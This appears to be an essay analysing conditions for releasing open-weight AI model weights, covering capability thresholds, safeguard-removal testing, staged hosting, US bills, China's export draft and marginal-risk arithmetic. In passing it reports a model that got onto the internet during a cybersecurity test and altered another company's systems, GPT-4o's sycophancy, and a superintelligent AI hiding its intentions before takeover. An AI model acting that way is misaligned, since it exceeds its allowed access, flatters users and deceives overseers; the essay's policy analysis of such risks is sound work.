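In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had chosen a sensible rule, provided it would have withheld the model after a bad result. He was uneasy about comparing new models with those already available, because each release becomes the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own method. If ten releases each raise the highest available level of a dangerous ability by 5%, the last leaves it 63% above where it started, although no single increase looks significant. A rule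 based on marginal risk therefore also needs an absolute limit, such as the one OpenAI had.

Mowshowitz still called the release of gpt-oss a huge mistake, mainly because he expected Chinese companies to train their own models on its outputs, a risk that tests for misuse don't measure.

Other people he quotes were more positive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, praised the company for fine-tuning the model and for listing the advice it had rejected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, saw about a 25% chance that people would later judge the model to have been High, but thought that releasing it made the world safer on balance. His 25% isn't directly comparable with the 1.4% and 6.25% in the invented example, because a model can reach High capability without anyone using it to cause a disaster.

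OpenAI did all of this by choice. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. One company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A legal release condition would at least set the same minimum for every developer the law covers.

### Capability thresholds

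The simplest release condition is a limit on what the model can do. The developer tests the model and withholds the weights if it exceeds the limit. In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues argue that the limit should be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones. An open release gives everyone the weights at once, so a skilled team can remove the safeguards and share the modified model with people who could not have removed them themselves.

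The framework sorts models into three zones. The developer can publish a "green" model in full. It releases a "yellow" model gradually or with restrictions, for example to vetted researchers or through a hosted service, and suspends the release of a "red" model.

A model's zone can change as society's defences improve. For example, if every company that makes DNA to order checked its orders for dangerous sequences, a model with some knowledge of viruses would be less of a threat, and a developer that had withheld it could then publish it. Failing a threshold may therefore only delay a model's release.

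The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most capable models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define levels of risk in advance and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take the necessary steps, which may include withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. They must also protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or delete them, which helps prevent a release they did not choose.

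The code sets no numerical limits, so each company chooses its own. This is a weakness, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose lenient ones. But signatories must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework, and justify their decision in a report before they put a model on the market. The AI Office can therefore see the kind of criteria that METR asked OpenAI to publish, though the public may see only a summary.

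### Tests that assume someone will remove the safeguards

A threshold's usefulness depends on how well the model is tested against it. Tse and colleagues recommend that testers try everything a later user could do to the weights, including fine-tuning, merging, pruning and compression. The European Commission's chapter requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers they are worried about. It also calls for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is a fair example of what both documents call for, although OpenAI tried fewer kinds of modification than Tse and colleagues list.

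The US government has a voluntary programme for reviewing advanced models before release, but in August 2026 it apparently excluded open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, finds this hard to justify. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why that business decision should exempt the new model from the tests the old one had to go through.

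Testers can remove an open model's safeguards themselves, as OpenAI did, and measure what the model can do without them. This test is more informative for an open model than for a hosted one, and it answers the objection that testing open models is pointless because users can remove whatever safeguards the testers approved. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning it or distilling it into another model. That is true but a weaker reply, because a host can notice such attempts and close the account.

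A more serious objection is that tests miss later improvements. Testers can measure only what today's methods get out of a model, but copies of it will still exist when people have better methods. Many of gpt-oss's failures in the cybersecurity tests had little to do with hacking. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Better software around the model might fix some of these faults without changing the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate set-ups, in which a model delegates tasks to copies of itself or other models, have improved results elsewhere.

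Cheaper computing could have a similar effect. Extrapolating from their results, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional-level challenges if given 367 attempts at each. That many attempts would probably attract attention on a live system, but an attacker searching published code for flaws could make them without being noticed, and the computing they require gets cheaper every year.

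The European code deals with this by requiring a safety margin for improvements after the test, but nobody knows how large the margin should be. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang also cites Anthropic's admission that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

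If Krueger is right, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish advanced weights only after demonstrating safety, whereas the signatories of the July 2026 industry letter want protections to respond to demonstrated harms. Strictly requiring proof of safety could block every highly capable open model, because no test can provide it. A rule that allows publication unless a test finds a danger will sometimes let a dangerous model through. A regulator could take a middle course by also holding back models that come close to the limit and retesting them after a fixed period with newer methods.

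### Hosted access first

A developer can also learn about a model by letting people use it before publishing the weights. The European Commission's chapter lists this as one example of a safety measure, suggesting that a company might keep the weights private at first and gradually widen access as it monitors use.

Z.ai did something like this in August 2026. It had hosted GLM-5.2 for only three days before publishing the weights, but it released GLM-5.3 in stages because of concerns about misuse. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.ai staff helped write this account, so it isn't independent evidence that the process worked well. But the staged release shows that a company committed to open release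 can accept a delay.

Hosted use is a good way to reveal faults that appear in ordinary conversations. OpenAI tested the sycophantic version of GPT-4o and still released it, but recognised the problem within days once millions of people were using it. Hosting also gives outside researchers time to look for ways around the safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

Hosted use reveals much less about what people could do by modifying the weights, because users of the service don't have them. Someone planning an attack also has a good reason to wait for the download instead of explaining the plan to a company that keeps records. The invented example assumed that a year of hosted use reveals every danger, which is too optimistic. The developer can fill part of this gap by testing deliberately modified versions during the same period.

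Outside researchers can help with those tests if they get more access than ordinary users. The European code generally requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. For a model awaiting publication, that version matters most because it is closest to what attackers will have.

### Approval by an outside body

A developer can apply a threshold, run tests and host a model before releasing its weights, and still make the final decision itself. But because the developer gets much of the benefit of publishing, in reputation and new users, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from a disaster, there is an argument for giving someone else a say in the decision.

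In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model before release, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether the model reliably does what people intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wants the tests to establish whether open models are riskier, so that lawmakers don't have to assume they are. But he doesn't say who would run the tests or what would happen to a model that failed. MacCarthy argues that reviews are ineffective unless the government can ban the models that fail.

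Amodei also thinks the tests would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement. He considers agreement possible on biological weapons because China has its own interest in preventing them. Without it, a country's release condition would still control what its own developers publish, but developers in other countries could keep publishing models.

Three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law, would go further than Amodei's statement. Hashim and colleagues reported on December 4, 2026, that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

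| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Likely effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | No binding federal safety standards | The government could block a model, but developers would have no fixed standard to meet |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Covers publication if "release" includes uploading weights |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Evaluators could examine a model while the company still holds every copy |

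The FRONTIER Act began as a milder bill, introduced on July 23 by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a proposal for audits and transparency reports. The bill also included incident reports and would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The revised version, from the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would leave stronger state laws in force. The timing of these duties matters a great deal for open weights, because an audit can change the decision to release them only if it happens before publication. Incident reports after release can only help people respond.

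The MONITOR Act comes closest to a pure release condition. Its effect on open weights would depend on whether a developer needs separate approvals to host a model and to publish its weights. Suppose a regulator approves a hosted service partly because the company screens requests and can close accounts. If that approval also allowed the company to publish the weights six months later, the regulator's reasons would no longer apply. A well-drafted law would treat publication as a new release, even if the model had not changed.

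The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A court might struggle to apply this to a published model that a stranger had modified, because it would have to decide whose intentions count. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, which is normal for a new regulator, but any weights developers published in the meantime would stay in circulation.

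Congress also advanced a bill in September 2026 to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Promoting open release is compatible with setting conditions on it if the conditions apply only to the most capable models.

#### The burden on small developers

Critics of approval systems worry that they entrench large firms, which can pay for the tests and wait for approval. The figures for gpt-oss give this worry some support. Mowshowitz puts the computing cost of training the larger model at between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. If the developer also had to spend $1 million on computing to simulate an attacker, its computing bill would rise by 12% to 24%, not counting the cost of biologists or lawyers. The same $1 million would be trivial for a company spending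 hundreds of millions on a model.

Lawmakers have tried to limit this burden by scaling duties to the size of the company. The original FRONTIER Act did so, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The European code lets small companies submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help. Scaling makes sense for paperwork but not for the test itself, because a dangerous model does as much harm whether a small company or a large one publishes it. A government could instead run or pay for the tests of small developers' models.

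Keeping most models out of the system would help even more. The experts who led the drafting of the European chapter assumed that it would apply to only about five to 15 companies. They warned that the AI Act's computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it. Exempting any model no more capable than existing open ones would also spare small developers, though the exemption would need an absolute limit to prevent the gradual escalation that worried Mowshowitz.

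### Release conditions and free speech

In the United States, a law that requires permission to publish weights might violate the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which stop people from publishing something instead of penalising them afterwards. Whether that applies here depends partly on whether model weights count as speech.

American courts have faced a similar question about software. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. The court later withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The comparison with weights is imperfect because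 nobody writes a model's weights by hand or can read them like source code. But researchers do publish weights so that others can study how a model works.

Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court treated a program for breaking DVD copy protection as speech but still upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted the program's function. Lawmakers could similarly defend a release condition based on whether a model can help people build weapons, but they would have much more trouble defending one based on the political opinions in its output.

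A licensing system could include free-speech protections like those Vagle recommends. The Supreme Court described some in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the censor to decide quickly, take the matter to court and prove its case there. A regulator of model weights could work under similar rules. It would publish its criteria and have a fixed deadline, after which the developer could release the weights unless the regulator had gone to court.

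These protections conflict with the argument for caution. The most cautious rule would make the developer prove that its model is safe and might delay release for a year, but the *Freedman* rules make the government prove its case and give it little time to prepare. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by requiring the same period of hosted use for every model above a published capability limit. Officials would then have little discretion over whose model is delayed, and they could use the period to gather the evidence they would need in court. Meanwhile, the developer could still sell access to the model and publish research about it. If a court decided that a year is too long, the regulator would have to rely mainly on tests that take weeks, as OpenAI's did.

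## Does holding back one model matter if others are released?

A developer that has to wait before publishing its weights can object that another company will soon publish a comparable model anyway, so the delay would deprive people of a useful model without protecting anyone. This objection is harder to answer than the claim that release conditions ban openness, because it could be true of even a well-designed rule. But people who make it often forget that the other company's model would bring the benefits as well as the harms.

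### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models, search engines, textbooks and other tools. If people can already get instructions for growing a certain bacterium from five downloadable models, a sixth with equally good instructions adds almost no risk on that point, even if its answers look alarming. A regulator that ignored marginal risk would block releases for no benefit.

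Marginal risk describes one release at a time, but small increases can add up over a series of releases, as Wallace and colleagues warned about their own tests of gpt-oss. A similar problem arises when several companies are ready to publish at once. If ten companies have equally dangerous models, each can truthfully tell the regulator that its own release would add very little, because the other nine are going ahead. If the regulator accepts this argument from all ten, they all publish, and together they create the whole danger. A rule that bound all ten would defeat the argument, so it is stronger against one country's rule than against an international one.

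One company's release can also change its rivals' plans, which the objection assumes are fixed. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that its director of product, Li Zixuan, said the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 behind an API, then went back to publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8. It also followed Moonshot in asking outside hosts for a share of their revenue, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). Companies evidently watch each other, so holding back one model might lead to fewer releases elsewhere, but it might also leave a gap in the market for a rival to fill.

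### Counting benefits and harms the same way

In the earlier example, a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous was worth −60 if the developer published it at once and 67 if the developer hosted it for a year first. Now suppose that a rival is about to publish a model that would supply 90% of the effect anyway. A developer that wants to publish may reason that only a tenth of the harm would be its own doing:

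Discounting only the harm: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × (0.1 × 1,500) = 75

By this method publishing at once beats even waiting, which is worth 71.5. But the developer has taken credit for all the good its model does while assigning nine-tenths of the damage to its rival. If the rival's model would help attackers almost as much, it would presumably help hospitals almost as much too. Treating both alike gives a different answer:

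Discounting benefit and harm: 0.1 × (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,500) = −6

The release still does more harm than good. The same discount reduces the value of waiting from 67 to 6.7, so waiting is still the better choice.

The rival reduces the advantage of waiting over publishing at once from 127 units to 12.7. If an approval process took 20 units of value from society per model, it would be well worth having without the rival but not with it. The sound version of the objection is therefore that a rule may not be worthwhile if it only delays what everyone will soon have anyway.

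A rival's model may also replace more of the benefits than the harms, or the reverse, but a developer that relies on such a difference should show why it exists. An attacker may need only one capable model, so a second adds little danger, while customers still gain from the competition between the two. But if the rival filtered dangerous biology out of its training data, its model would supply most of the benefit and little of the harm. In the example, publishing at once does more good than harm only if the share of harm it adds is less than 60% of the share of benefit it adds. It is better than waiting only if the share of harm is less than about 12% of the share of benefit.

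### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

If the rival's model is still months away, holding back the first one gains those months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months in mid-October.

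In August, Webster had said the consensus in Silicon Valley was a gap of roughly six months. The overall gap may have narrowed since then, though a consensus and a calculation aren't strictly comparable. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind. His estimate is based on computing power instead of test scores, so it is a better guide to who can train the next generation of models than to what people can download now.

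For a release condition, though, the important comparison is with the best model that people can already download. If the US government had blocked a model of Ergo's standard in December 2026, anyone could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about three months ahead of it. The block would have done little to limit attackers unless the blocked model had some unusual ability. But if an American company had wanted to publish the weights of a model as capable as the best closed one, blocking the release would have kept the strongest abilities out of open circulation for about three months, and perhaps twice that in cybersecurity.

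### What a few months can buy

The blogger Scott Alexander also puts the gap at about six months. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that this lead gives the developers of closed models time to warn everyone else and plan a response. For example, Anthropic first restricted its Mythos model to organisations it trusted so that they could repair the flaws the model found, including old ones in the operating system OpenBSD. If finding the flaws in the most important systems, repairing them and installing the fixes takes four months, a six-month lead is long enough, but three months would be too short.

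Attackers may also need some time after a release. Webster points out that a skilled security team found those flaws using Mythos and Anthropic's computing power. An attacker would also need expertise and resources, and he leaves open whether anyone who wants to attack China has both and lacks only a better open model. The open models' safeguards won't add much delay. A joint US–UK government analysis that Webster cites rated the top Chinese models well behind the American ones at offensive hacking, but found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work.

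If Amodei is right that defences against biological threats take years to build, a delay that lasts only until the next company releases a model with the same ability would help much less against a biological threat than against a software flaw. In a few months, companies that make DNA to order might add a dangerous sequence to their checks, but nobody could develop a new vaccine, test it and distribute it widely. To give defenders enough time, most of the leading developers would have to hold back models with that ability, or remove it before release.

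### Kimi K3 and the American response

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known leaderboard for frontend coding (building the visible parts of websites). CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) says it was the first Chinese model to do so. AKE Group's *China* (2026) reported that it came third among model families on several broader benchmarks, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

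Moonshot did not upload the full weights until July 27, a day ahead of schedule, so for eleven days it could still have withheld them. The US government had no authority to make it do so, but the Chinese government could have. Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised the Chinese government still allowed such a capable model to be released with open weights.

Besides sanctions over distillation, people in Washington discussed banning open-weight models by country of origin or requiring labels that name the country. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) objected on the day Moonshot uploaded the weights, accusing the United States of stigmatising Chinese companies on "groundless pretexts" (unofficial translation).

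None of these measures could have removed K3 from circulation, though sanctions might have discouraged or slowed its successor. Cheung and Wang concluded in August that the United States had no legal tool to control weights, although it may be able to stop American companies from hosting them.

Amodei proposed policies to slow the companies that were catching up. Besides safety tests, he called for tighter controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment that reach authoritarian governments, and for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. If these policies worked, the next comparable open model would arrive later, so holding one back would gain more time, but they would do nothing about a company that had already caught up. They would also slow Anthropic's competitors, so the evidence for them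 deserves close scrutiny.

### China's debate about open weights

Since Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, Beijing's policy largely determines whether someone else will release a model that one developer holds back. So far the government has had good reasons to allow releases. Cheung and Wang explain that releases partly make up for China's shortage of computing power, because developers around the world improve the models. Releases also let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the models, and let the government, banks and army run AI offline without a foreign supplier that could cut them off.

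A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that releasing the largest models adds little risk for China. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to use them in a way that threatens China, and that the one country with enough, the United States, already has better models. This argument is reasonable about rival states but less so about criminals, because a small group with a single eight-chip server could run K3.

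Chinese scholars have proposed "tiered governance", with stricter rules for more sensitive models. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, the law scholar Chen Bing suggested three tiers. Developers of basic technology would only have to file with a regulator. Frontier technology would be subject to a security assessment and export controls. Technology central to national security would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to forbid publication of any weights that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems.

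In July, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, the options included simple licensing for weaker models, closer monitoring of stronger ones and, at the strictest, a ban on public release. On October 1, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that the most powerful Chinese models would not stay freely downloadable.

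Two weeks later, on October 16, the government published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. The table combines details from AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

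| Technology or activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data | Export prohibited |
| Technology for generating malicious code | Export prohibited |
| Technology for discovering software vulnerabilities | Export restricted |
| Other exports of open-source technology | Simplified licensing |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
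| Foreign use through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |

Only the requirement that exporters register certain transfers of technology abroad took effect immediately, on October 16. The new prohibitions and restrictions were proposals open for public comment until November 15, and they depend on final rules.

The draft takes nearly the opposite approach to the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which the Commerce Department treated use of a hosted model as an export. China's ministry would not restrict hosted use but would control transfers of the technology. This better reflects how the technology works, because a host can still cut off a foreign customer later. The exemption for public technology is equally realistic, but it gives a company that expects stricter rules a reason to publish before they take effect.

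The effect of the rules will depend largely on how officials treat the first upload of a new model. If a developer needs a licence before putting weights on Hugging Face, the rules will set a condition for release. If the upload itself places the model in the public domain, and so outside the controls, the rules will hardly affect open release.

Chinese companies kept publishing models in the meantime. The weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were available for download by October 22, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, before the comment period ended. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a sign of a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that the draft shows Beijing can stop the outflow, though it isn't doing so now. The second reading fits the autumn's releases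 better. An American regulator can't yet assume that China will hold back a model because the United States does, but it also can't assume that Chinese companies will always publish their best work.

### Waiting for a first serious incident

If restricting one company achieves little while others keep releasing models, perhaps governments should wait until an incident persuades most of them to act. Alexander makes a version of this argument on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks voters hate paying to prepare for a disaster but demand drastic action after one, so people worried about AI should save their political influence for dangers where the first warning would come too late. He includes a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready. He doesn't include criminal misuse of open weights, because he expects that criminals would do billions of dollars of damage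 by hacking and that governments would then ban open weights long before the internet collapsed.

Alexander extends this argument to biological attacks, with less confidence. Most terrorists who try them fail, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times more effective, so he expects a small attack to alarm governments before a huge one becomes possible. He acknowledges that the argument's main weakness is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that there might be no attempts between those two points.

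Some invented numbers illustrate how much this depends on speed. Going from twice as effective to about 1,000 times as effective requires nine doublings. That would take four and a half years at six months per doubling, or a year and a half at two months. If someone attempts an AI-assisted attack at random, once every two years on average, the chance of at least one attempt during that interval is about 89% in the slow case and 53% in the fast one. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and more frequent attempts would raise both probabilities. But an attempt serves as a warning only if investigators discover that a model helped, and an attacker who used a downloaded copy may leave no record of it.

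Even a ban passed immediately after the first incident would stop only later releases. The models already published would remain available, including the one the attacker used. They might make attackers twice as effective or 100 times as effective, depending on how capable models had become by then. Slow lawmaking makes this worse. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro little more than three months after K3, so a ban that took six months to pass could come after another release or two from the same company.

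These leftover models may become less useful for hacking well-maintained systems as software companies fix the flaws the models can find, though people will also find better ways to use them. Alexander's argument is therefore fairly persuasive for hacking. It is weaker for biology, because people's vulnerability to a pathogen can't be fixed the way a software flaw can, and a model that explains how to make one stays dangerous until society has a defence against it.

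Waiting would also work better if the first incident involved a closed model. Webster reports that several Chinese experts expect American companies to encounter new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block comparable open releases or require specific fixes. A gap of three to seven months would make that possible but leave little time. A closed model is most plausible as the source of the first incident if the model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend, since such behaviour would probably appear first in the most advanced systems. It is less plausible for deliberate misuse, because criminals have good reason to prefer an open model whose safeguards they can remove.

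Bengio and colleagues describe the general problem as an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Alexander mainly advises campaigners on where to use their influence. He doesn't object to otherwise good policies that happen to restrict open weights, and these could include testing every advanced model before release. A legislature that shares his view of politics could also pass a stricter release condition now and have it take effect only after a specified kind of incident. That would avoid months of drafting during which developers would publish more models, but the condition would still come too late for the model that caused the incident.
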